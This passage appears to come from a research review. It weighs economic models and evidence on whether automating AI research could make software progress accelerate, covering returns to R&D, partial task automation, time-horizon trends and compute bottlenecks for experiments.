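Even the figure for training efficiency is an inference, because no company trains the same model every year to measure how much compute it saves. Researchers collect data on published models and use statistics to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better algorithms. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that these estimates can be biased if companies with better algorithms also choose different amounts of compute.

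Suppose a company has ten times as much compute as its rivals and algorithms that are twice as efficient, so its model performs as if it had 20 times the compute. A researcher who can't observe the quality of the algorithms will attribute the whole difference to compute. When the whole industry later uses ten times as much compute, the researcher will expect a 20-fold effect from that alone. They will therefore underestimate how much the algorithms improved, which makes their estimate of r too low.

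If companies with better algorithms use less compute, perhaps because they need less, the estimate of r is too high instead of too low. Whitfill found in a simple simulation that the bias can be large, but didn't establish which case is more common. Even without this bias, the statistical uncertainty is considerable. Eth and Davidson cite a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the doubling time of language models' training efficiency. For the same growth in research input, r would be 2.8 times as high with a 5-month doubling time as with a 14-month one.

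### Is r above one?

The value of r for language models was probably above 1 in the recent past, when researchers and compute were growing together. The estimate based on papers is well above 1, and the one based on OpenAI is only slightly below 1. Both leave out post-training gains and much of the outside research. This shows that software improved faster than the resources going into it, but not that labour alone could have sustained that pace.

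With compute fixed, the evidence doesn't put r clearly above or below the threshold. After Ho and Whitfill's correction, the estimate for language models is 0.63. Gains missing from the measurements would have to raise it by about 60% to bring it back to the threshold. That is less than the doubling Eth and Davidson allow for improvements outside training methods. The missing gains would have to multiply the estimate for computer vision by 2.4 and the one for OpenAI by about three, which is possible only if new capabilities also add a great deal.

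A reader who accepts the full correction for compute and is unsure about the missing gains should therefore expect r to be below 1. A reader who thinks compute accounts for less than half of research input, or that post-training work has progressed as fast as training methods, can reasonably expect r to be above 1.

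## When AI can do only part of the research

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does all the research and that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Both assumptions are doubtful. AI companies will probably automate some kinds of research well before others, and until they automate the rest, progress will depend partly on human researchers. Extra copies of a weak model help with work that splits into many easy pieces, such as running the same test at a hundred settings. They help much less with a step that none of them can manage, such as noticing that the test measures the wrong thing.

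Economists model partial automation by splitting research into many tasks and specifying which ones machines can do. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) built such a model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which people can do every task and machines can do a share that grows over time.

### Tasks that only people can do

How much partial automation helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is above 1, enough output on the automated tasks can replace the rest, and people become unnecessary. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit total output. Aghion and colleagues mostly use values below 1 and call this "weak link" production. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give an extreme case: if output is infinite on every task but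 one, total output equals the output of that one task.

A project that passes through ten teams in turn illustrates a σ of 0.5. Each team has 100 researchers and needs a month for its part. AI then takes over the work of eight teams and finishes it instantly. The company moves the freed staff to the other two teams, which grow to 500 people each and now need a fifth of a month each. The project takes 0.4 months instead of ten, so research goes 25 times as fast. Making the AI better at the eight teams' work can't shorten the project further.

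Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates similar limits for research in general, assuming that machines initially account for a third of research spending. If σ is 0.5, infinitely good AI on the tasks machines already do would make research 2.25 times as fast. The limit would rise to 4 times the original speed if AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, and to 225 times if it took over 90% of them. Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields with a median σ of about 0.5, though these estimates are based on differences between researchers, not machines. He expects much larger gains in fields such as software design, where thinking makes up nearly all the work.

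A 25-fold speed-up is large, but it happens once, and growth then slows again as ideas get harder to find. Aghion and colleagues found that automation can sustain growth if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The same people then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a growing workforce. Growth stays steady rather than accelerating because the model fixes the pace of automation in advance, but in AI research, better AI would also automate tasks faster.

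In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the whole US economy, automation does respond to progress. Growth becomes explosive only when machines take over the last tasks that hold back output. Even if every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, that happens around 2060. AI research could automate much sooner, but its progress might also become explosive only after the last such tasks are automated. Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

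### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli applies the task model to AI research and lets AI progress feed back into it through capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much output each unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. Multiplying efficiency by the fixed stock of inference compute gives the supply of automated research labour.

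Getting better at a task AI can already do counts as a gain in efficiency, because Tadepalli assumes that doing a task outstandingly well is worth the same as doing it adequately at a lower cost. More copies of an AI can therefore make up for lower quality on a task it can do, but no number of copies can complete a task that AI can't do.

The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a company with 1,000 human researchers, using σ = 0.5. The last column shows how many human researchers would produce the same research without AI.

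| | Share of tasks AI can do | Automated labour, in researchers | Total research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10,000 | 9,600 |
| Efficiency rises 100-fold | 80% | 1,000,000 | 24,600 |
| Capability rises | 99% | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Both rise | 99% | 1,000,000 | 926,000 |

When only efficiency improves, a hundred times as much automated labour produces about 2.6 times as much research. The people working on the last fifth of the tasks limit total output, which can never pass 25,000. When only capability improves, the company has to spread the same 10,000 artificial researchers over more tasks, and output rises by just 14%. It can't go above 11,000, the output if everyone, human and artificial, worked at full effect. When both improve, output rises almost a hundredfold.

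For progress to keep accelerating, research output has to grow faster than ideas get harder to find. This requires two conditions:

- Efficiency: λη > β
- Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

As before, each doubling of the software level A multiplies automated labour by 2^η. Each doubling also divides the share of tasks that only people can do by 2^μ (mu). The capability condition includes 1 − σ because a smaller human share raises the limit on research output more when tasks are easier to substitute for each other.

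Suppose λ and β are both 1 and σ is 0.5, so that each doubling of A requires twice as much research output to keep the growth rate steady. If η is 2 and μ is 0.25, each doubling quadruples automated labour but shrinks the human share by only 16%. Even with unlimited AI, research output could then rise by at most 41% per doubling, so progress eventually slows. If instead η is 0.5 and μ is 2, the human share falls by three quarters with each doubling, but automated labour grows by only 41%, and progress slows again.

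### Measuring how fast AI takes over tasks

No public list shows which AI research tasks companies have automated, so Tadepalli infers the pace of automation from models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes with 50% probability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the horizon of leading models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023.

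Tadepalli converts a time horizon into a share of tasks by assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The automated share is then the share of working hours researchers spend on tasks shorter than the horizon. If a tenth of all hours go into tasks longer than a week, for example, AI with a one-week horizon can do 90% of the work.

The calculation also depends on how task lengths are distributed. Tadepalli assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so each time a length cutoff doubles, the same fraction of the remaining hours is in tasks above the new cutoff. Human completion times for 96 of METR's tasks suggest that this fraction is about 40%. Each doubling of the horizon would therefore automate 60% of the work that people still do. If people do 20% of the work now, they would do 8% after one doubling and about 3% after two.

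The calculation would be the same if automation required an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The higher threshold would shorten the horizons, but METR found that they double equally fast at either level, and the calculation depends only on the rate of growth.

Part of the growth in horizons comes from larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out. Tadepalli credits software with 46% of it, so software alone would double the horizon about every 285 days. The calculation, with continuous yearly growth rates, is:

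1. The human share of the work shrinks at a rate of 1.16, or about 69% a year.
2. With σ at 0.61, the limit that human work places on research output rises at a rate of 1.16 / 0.39, or about 3.0.
3. Research staff at leading companies grew at a rate of 0.86. Dividing 3.0 by 0.86 gives capability returns of 3.45, after allowing for rounding.

Each doubling of research effort thus raises the limit about 11-fold, although a twofold rise would be enough. Returns for efficiency are much closer to the threshold. Efficiency grew at a rate of 0.92, and dividing that by the same 0.86 gives a return of 1.07.

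The estimate of capability returns is well above the threshold, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people longer than four hours, and those 15 determine the 60% figure. If Tadepalli had fitted the distribution to all tasks over an hour, each doubling of the horizon would automate only about 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns would be about 1.4. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research, so the 0.61 comes from an economic model of AI automation. If σ were 0, meaning that no task can make up for any other, capability returns would be about 1.3. With both changes, they would be about 0.5, well below the threshold.

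METR's tasks are also tidier than real research. They have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and the average task has about three of the 16 features that METR lists as making work messy. Choosing a research direction has no automatic score, so AI could complete METR tasks that take people just as long well before it could choose a research direction itself.

Horizons have also become harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models fail few of the tasks. The blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

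### What the simulations found

To account for this uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges based on published estimates.

| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

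The median for capability is well below the central estimate because the ranges extend further down than up. For example, σ ranges from 0 to 0.83, so its average is near 0.4 instead of 0.61.

Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in another 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, so slow efficiency gains are the more likely obstacle.

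The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. Knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove only 24% of that uncertainty. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Published estimates of this rate differ by more than a factor of ten. One, based on the falling price of running open models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, is 1.17 a year. Two based on training efficiency are 0.99 for language models and 0.92 for computer vision. The fourth is 0.09, because it counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the price-based estimate and a sixth to each of the others. Efficiency returns would be 1.36 using the price-based estimate alone, about 0.1 using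 the lowest alone, and about 1.26 if the lowest were dropped. The central estimate is close to 1 partly because of the weights Tadepalli chose.

This is one reason the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It is the share of draws that meet both conditions, and other reasonable ranges or weights would change it. The data also come from years when people did nearly all the research, and they don't all cover the same years.

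The 49% figure also depends on the model being correct, and the model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. A shortage of compute for experiments or training could prevent an explosion even in draws where both conditions hold.

The model also omits factors that could make an explosion more likely. It doesn't cover full automation, and it has no separate role for AI whose research taste, or sense of which experiments are worth running, is better than any human's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that improvements in taste alone could make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the taste of AI systems with that of human experts, suggests that taste is improving along with general ability. Since GPT-5.2, its multiplier for taste has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index,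 a measure of general ability.

The two conditions describe what eventually happens if software keeps improving without limit. Even if one of them fails, progress can speed up for a while, as in the table where efficiency alone raised research output 2.6-fold.

### When the speed-up is temporary

AI may speed up some kinds of improvement and not others. Cunningham and colleagues model software with two necessary parts, where total compute is the sum of what each part uses and AI helps improve only one. If each part initially uses half the compute and AI makes one ten times as efficient, total compute falls by 45% and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold gain in that part brings the total improvement to only 1.98-fold, and further gains there can never raise it above 2-fold.

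At first, the part that AI improves accounts for a large share of the cost, so the feedback loop may be strong enough for progress to accelerate. As that share shrinks, the loop weakens and the "growth spurt" ends, unless AI starts improving the other part too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a trained model cheaper to run, and least where it takes many, such as redesigning the network. More artificial researchers of the same kind wouldn't prevent the slowdown, because the bottleneck is in the software they are trying to improve.

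Even within one kind of software, AI may find the easy improvements and miss the difficult ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, while AI agents pick faster and more cheaply but reach only the low ones. The apples left on the tree are:

apples left = s × e^(−H−M) + (1−s) × e^(−H)

Here s is the share of apples low enough for AI to reach, and H and M measure how thoroughly people and machines have searched. The tree starts full, so the answer is a fraction of all the apples.

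Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 60 of them low enough for AI to reach, and people have already picked half at every height. Of the 50 left, AI can reach 30. An AI agent quickly picks those 30, but running it again yields almost nothing because the other 20 are too high. One agent might do as much as a person does in a week, but two agents won't do two weeks' work. People then keep picking a constant fraction of what remains, as they did before.

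Each new generation of models would therefore cause a jump in progress instead of a lasting acceleration. Progress might still look smooth, because companies release models often and human discoveries give the agents new things to improve.

Cunningham and Shetty support this with examples up to March 2026. In a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2 as quickly as possible, participants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a training method that people invented, had saved 21%, while two changes by AI systems saved about 1% each. In another project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program. About 20 of them helped, and together they made training around 11% faster, mostly by adjusting existing settings. Cunningham and Shetty value such work at about a week of professional labour in one passage and around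 a month in another. Newer agents should be able to find harder improvements, but they too would run out of ones they can find.

This matters for estimates of r, which describe the state of software with a single number. Two programs can be equally efficient even though one has many easy improvements left and the other has only difficult ones. Researchers who estimated r just after new agents had made the easy improvements would probably overestimate how fast progress would continue.

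The apple-picking model can also produce self-sustaining acceleration if the apples that AI picks make the next generation taller. If each extra centimetre of reach exposes enough apples to add another 1.2 centimetres in the next generation, the gains grow from one generation to the next. If each centimetre adds only 0.8 centimetres, an initial gain of one centimetre leads to a total of five, and the process stops.

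The outcome depends on how many software improvements are only slightly too hard for current AI to find. If there are few, AI agents could stall even if many harder improvements remain, though people could help them past this gap by continuing to do research.

Cunningham and Shetty assume that AI labour is plentiful and that each generation of agents finds every improvement within its reach. Tadepalli objects that this ignores efficiency, which determines how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. Cunningham and Shetty call their model of self-improvement a proof of concept. To make forecasts with it, researchers would need to know how many improvements lie just beyond what current agents can find.

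## Whether experiments need more compute

Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a neural network or its training method will help, so they usually have to train models with and without the change and compare the results, which takes compute. If a company automated its research without adding chips, it would have far more researchers proposing ideas but no more compute to test them. Suppose 2,000 people share 100,000 chips, or 50 each. If a million artificial researchers replaced them, ten would share each chip, and most would spend their time waiting to run experiments.

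AI researchers could use the chips more carefully than people do, but that gain runs out once every experiment is as efficient as it can be. After that, each new idea takes more experiments to find, and progress slows. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the equation with labour as its only input overstates the case for an explosion if better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute that experiments need. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead treats experiment compute as the only input, partly to keep the model simple. Under that assumption, adding artificial researchers wouldn't speed up progress, however many there were.

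### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports on documents shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running models. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, with the cost spread over several years. Epoch AI took this to mean about $2 billion of actual spending in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two together to get $5 billion. The documents included projections for the last months of the year, so these totals are approximate.

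Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. The largest was GPT-4.5's, which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give roughly $400 million. Together, the final runs cost about $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern as at OpenAI in two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts before selling shares in Hong Kong. Final runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million in R&D compute spending and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and for models the companies never released. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, for example after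 a failed job, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the money.

A company that ran short of compute for experiments couldn't free up much by cutting other uses. If OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024, it would have had about 11% more compute for other research. If it had also stopped serving customers, it would have had about 50% more, but artificial researchers would need some of that compute to run.

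Large tests are especially scarce. A test at 1% of GPT-4.5's scale would have cost about $4 million, so OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion would have paid for about 1,100 of them a year. A million artificial researchers could each run one such test every 900 years, or one about every nine years at 0.01% of GPT-4.5's scale.

Companies have so far eased this shortage by buying more compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Past progress therefore gives little direct evidence of what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

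### A limit on the speed-up

Whether more labour can make up for missing compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here applied to labour and compute instead of to different research tasks. The standard formula is:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, K is compute, L is labour, and α is the weight on compute. Y, K and L each equal 1 at today's level. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily compute and labour can substitute for each other, and it is related to σ by σ = 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is below 0, σ is below 1, and a fixed amount of compute limits the pace of research no matter how much labour a company adds.

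Davidson works through an example in a 2025 note for Forethought, with equal weights and a ρ of −0.2:

1. With compute fixed at 1, the formula becomes Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5).
2. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero.
3. Y therefore approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 2^5, or 32.

Even an unlimited number of artificial researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast. The table shows the speed-up for other values of ρ.

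| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Raising σ from 0.83 to 0.91 raises the limit from 32 to 1,024, and economists can rarely measure σ that precisely. But with ten times the labour, the same change in σ makes almost no difference.

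### When acceleration would stop

Davidson wrote the note partly in reply to researchers at Epoch AI, who had pointed to a study of US manufacturing that put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. They argued that a σ this low would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculated a maximum speed-up of about sixfold but wasn't sure where the tenfold figure came from.

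One possible answer comes from the condition for acceleration, which is that r × s stays above 1. Here r is the return when labour and compute grow together, and s is the elasticity of research output with respect to labour. With equal weights, s starts at 0.5, so 1% more labour produces 0.5% more research, and it falls as labour becomes plentiful relative to compute. With a ρ of −0.4 and an r of 3, acceleration stops once labour has grown a little less than sixfold. With an r of 3.5, it stops just before labour has grown tenfold. Labour grows in proportion to software in this model, so software would also have improved less than tenfold.

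Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, and argues that the exact value in that range matters little until labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. That is roughly right for the size of the speed-up, because a thousand times the labour would speed up progress dramatically at either end of the range, by a factor of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if it is 0.

But whether progress then keeps accelerating depends heavily on the exact value of ρ. With a thousand times the labour and a ρ of −0.2, s is only 0.2, so r would have to exceed 5, which is higher than any of the central estimates. If ρ is 0, an r above 2 is enough. Automation could therefore greatly speed up progress without starting an explosion, unless the number of experiments also grows.

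### Do estimates from the wider economy apply?

Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to between about 2 and 100 times. He considers them weak evidence about AI research because they usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or millions. This is a good reason to distrust the exact limits in the table, but it doesn't show that they are too low, since labour could become less useful at these extremes than the formula implies.

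Estimates over longer periods tend to give values of ρ closer to 0. Davidson cites Charles Jones's explanation that businesses struggle to use a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invent ways of working that suit the new mix of labour and capital. Davidson adds that artificial researchers who think quickly might reorganise AI research in days or weeks instead of decades. They would still need to find methods that use little compute, and testing those methods might take a lot of compute.

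As an extreme case, Davidson imagines AI systems doing all of an experiment's arithmetic by reasoning through each step, so that labour replaces compute completely. He doesn't consider this practical. It also wouldn't help on a fixed stock of chips, because AI systems run on chips too, and reasoning through the arithmetic would take far more computing power than running the experiment.

His remaining arguments are about the quality of the researchers, the many ways of improving AI, and the falling amount of compute each experiment needs, none of which has a close equivalent in a factory.

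### Better researchers and better experiments

The economic estimates measure what happens when a business hires more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median guess was six times. That gain wouldn't require anyone better than today's best researchers, but nobody knows how much of it would remain if compute were fixed.

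Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 copies that each thought 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much labour. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. They thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast.

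In the formula with equal weights, 900 times the labour doubles the pace if ρ is about −1 and raises it 20-fold if ρ is about −0.07. The interviews therefore cover nearly the whole range in dispute. Davidson's view that a limit below 10 is implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, is also a judgement, based partly on conversations with researchers. The interviewees' estimates might have been lower for a software-only explosion, because the scenario let compute keep growing at its recent rate and included extra chips to run the copies. The interviewers found the five interviewees through their own professional contacts and consider them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

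The interviewees disagreed about how much choosing better experiments would help. One thought that many people already choose well, and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so researchers who chose better could find far more of them. Gains also came from stopping failed runs early and from avoiding misguided questions, which one researcher counted as a kind of bug.

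Gains from choosing experiments better are large but limited. About one change in 35 helped in Karpathy's project, so an agent with perfect foresight would have needed only about a thirty-fifth of the tests. To progress any faster, it would have had to think of changes that help more or run more tests.

### Improvements that need few experiments

Some improvements need little compute. One interviewee thought that companies could create many more specialised models by fine-tuning, because a shortage of skilled people limits this work more than a shortage of chips. They also expected artificial researchers to find better prompts and scaffolding. Another interviewee proposed having huge numbers of AI systems work together on hard problems, then training the next model to imitate their combined output. This would use compute to produce data rather than to test designs.

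Davidson argues that the formula assumes research is limited by its scarcest input, whereas AI companies need only one route that works. If small experiments, better scaffolding or self-generated data were enough to produce much more capable AI, it wouldn't matter that the other routes needed more chips.

This argument requires at least one route to keep producing improvements for a long time. If scaffolding could make AI at most ten times as useful, it would produce a growth spurt like the ones Cunningham and colleagues describe, and then the company would again have to wait for experiments. Several routes together would last longer, but nobody has measured how much improvement any of them can produce.

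### When better software makes experiments cheaper

Davidson's most important counterargument is that researchers need a certain number of experiments rather than a certain amount of compute. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to research, AI labor and experiments, then grow as software improves.

This could remove the bottleneck completely. In the formula, doubling both labour and the number of experiments doubles research output, whatever the value of σ. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, as in the simple equation without compute, even if labour can't replace experiments at all.

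Experiments may become cheaper more slowly than artificial researchers do, however. Suppose each doubling of software doubles labour but multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^κ (kappa), with κ below 1. If σ is below 1, experiments become the scarcer input, and progress eventually accelerates only if:

r × κ > 1

| κ | Experiments gained per doubling of software | r needed for lasting acceleration |
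|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Above 1 |
| 0.75 | 68% | Above 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 41% | Above 2 |
| 0.25 | 19% | Above 4 |
| 0 | None | No value is high enough |

Sceptics can reply that κ is close to 0 because the useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. A company with better training methods usually uses all its compute to train a more capable model, instead of training the same model with less compute, and then has to test ideas for improving the new model. If a trustworthy test takes 1% of the compute of a full training run, a company that uses a fixed amount of compute for tests and a fixed amount for the full run can run only as many tests as before, because better software improves the tests and the full run equally.

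Davidson responds that researchers may learn to predict the results of large runs from smaller and smaller tests. If tests at 0.1% of full scale became as informative as tests at 1%, the same chips could run ten times as many tests. Davidson also argues that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world can now run fewer experiments near that size. Progress didn't slow, as it should have if these large experiments were the bottleneck.

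The historical argument is weaker for individual companies. A leading company could have kept running the same number of large experiments, even as the worldwide total fell, if it raised its spending on experiments as fast as its spending on training. The research workforce also grew, which could have hidden a slowdown.

A company could also stop making its models more capable for a while and use software gains to reduce the compute needed for training and experiments. Experiments would then shrink along with full training runs, and κ could be close to 1. At first this would be what Ord calls an efficiency explosion, with more and more copies of equally capable AI. The company could later use the accumulated improvements in one large run to train a much better model, if methods developed on small runs still worked at that scale.

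### What companies' spending reveals

The only direct estimate of σ for AI research comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, who studied how four companies responded as the price of compute fell relative to wages. If labour and compute easily replace each other, a company should switch heavily to whichever becomes cheaper. If it needs both in fixed proportions, it should barely change the mix. They estimated σ from:

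ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage, and p is the price of compute. If wages doubled relative to compute prices, a company would use about 1.4 times as much compute per employee if σ is 0.5, and four times as much if σ is 2.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Whitfill and Wu constructed each variable as follows:

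- Employees: headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff.
- Wages: financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports filling the gaps.
- Compute prices: rental prices for the chips each company probably used, adjusted for how much computation a dollar bought.
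- Research compute: one third of the compute used to train each company's published models, in every year.

The last of these is the weakest. The one-third ratio comes from a press report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of that year's compute spending went to final training runs, so all other research and development used about nine times as much as the final runs, rather than a third as much. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the actual ratio stayed constant over time, but the results could be badly wrong if it changed.

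Whitfill and Wu estimated the equation in two ways. The first version uses labour and compute as the inputs to research, and it gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, labour could easily replace compute, and fixed hardware would set no limit on the speed-up. The second version uses labour and experiments near the size of the largest training runs. The number of these experiments is research compute divided by the compute for a full run, so this version adds the size of full runs to the equation. It gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

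Both estimates are based on the same companies and spending. They differ because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. For example, if the price of compute halves while full training runs use ten times as much of it, a test at 1% of full scale costs five times as much as before.

Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute over this period. Computation was getting cheaper, so if that is all researchers need, the shift in spending suggests that compute could replace labour. But tests near full scale were getting more expensive, and if researchers need those, the shift suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

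Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | σ with compute as an input | σ with near-frontier experiments as an input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimates in the second column stay at or below 0. Those in the first column are less stable, because calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. That is still so close to 1 that, with equal weights, the limit on the speed-up would be more than 300-fold.

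Whitfill and Wu note a problem with the first version. If compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it changes it completely. This counts in favour of the second version, but that version also has a serious problem. Setting research compute at a fixed third of training compute amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the second version fits the data almost perfectly. Because the data contain no independent measure of experiments, they can't provide a reliable estimate of how companies substitute between labour and experiments.

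The estimates also treat all employees as equally skilled, so they can't show whether smarter researchers would need fewer experiments. And they assume companies' spending reflects only what research requires, although companies may have bought chips in advance or struggled to hire quickly.

Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute lowered r for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. It assumed a σ of exactly 1, which lies between the two results. If σ is 2.58, labour can eventually replace compute, and an r of 1.89 would be enough for acceleration. If σ is close to 0, even 0.63 is too high, unless better software reduces the compute that experiments need.

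### Do tests have to grow with the largest models?

Which of the two versions is right depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. The researchers Forethought interviewed said that companies already run many small experiments before large ones, and that writing the code usually takes longer than running them. Artificial researchers could therefore run many more small experiments with little extra compute. But some methods work only in large models. One interviewee suggested that training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, though it worked for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

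Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates how much compute it took to develop 36 innovations behind two openly released language models, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required doubled every year. This supports the sceptics' view that experiments need more compute over time, but company budgets grew faster. OpenAI's spending on compute grew 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, and each dollar also bought more computation over time. The experiments behind these innovations may therefore have become smaller relative to the largest training runs, which would put κ above 0. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

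A University of Chicago team was more sceptical in an article for Epoch AI. They reviewed past research, ran some small tests, and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The two results are compatible if most innovations need little compute to test but the few most important ones need a lot. In that case, artificial researchers on fixed hardware would make many small improvements quickly but have to wait for the large ones.

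### Experiments that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much of their research spending goes to people, data, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. With several years of this data, Whitfill and Wu could replace their fixed one-third ratio with real figures. But the data would still reflect only what companies chose to buy, and companies often buy more chips because they expect a line of research to succeed.

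Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. In one, a company or funder would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each researcher improved an AI system. Because chance would determine who got more compute, differences in their results would show how much the compute contributed. This measurement would replace the 67% weight that they had to infer from OpenAI's budget.

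The organisers could also measure σ by varying labour, giving some teams many more AI agents. If the extra agents helped teams with many chips much more than teams with few, labour and compute would be strong complements. If they helped both equally, a shortage of chips would matter much less. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

Ho and Whitfill also propose that researchers develop new methods in small training runs and then check whether they still work in much larger ones. By repeating this at several sizes, researchers could find out how small a test can be before its results become unreliable, and whether that minimum rises as the largest models grow. They need these measurements to estimate κ.

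The largest checks would require as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them. The randomised trial would need less compute. However, it would probably compare budgets that differ by a factor of two or ten, while full automation could increase research labour a thousandfold.

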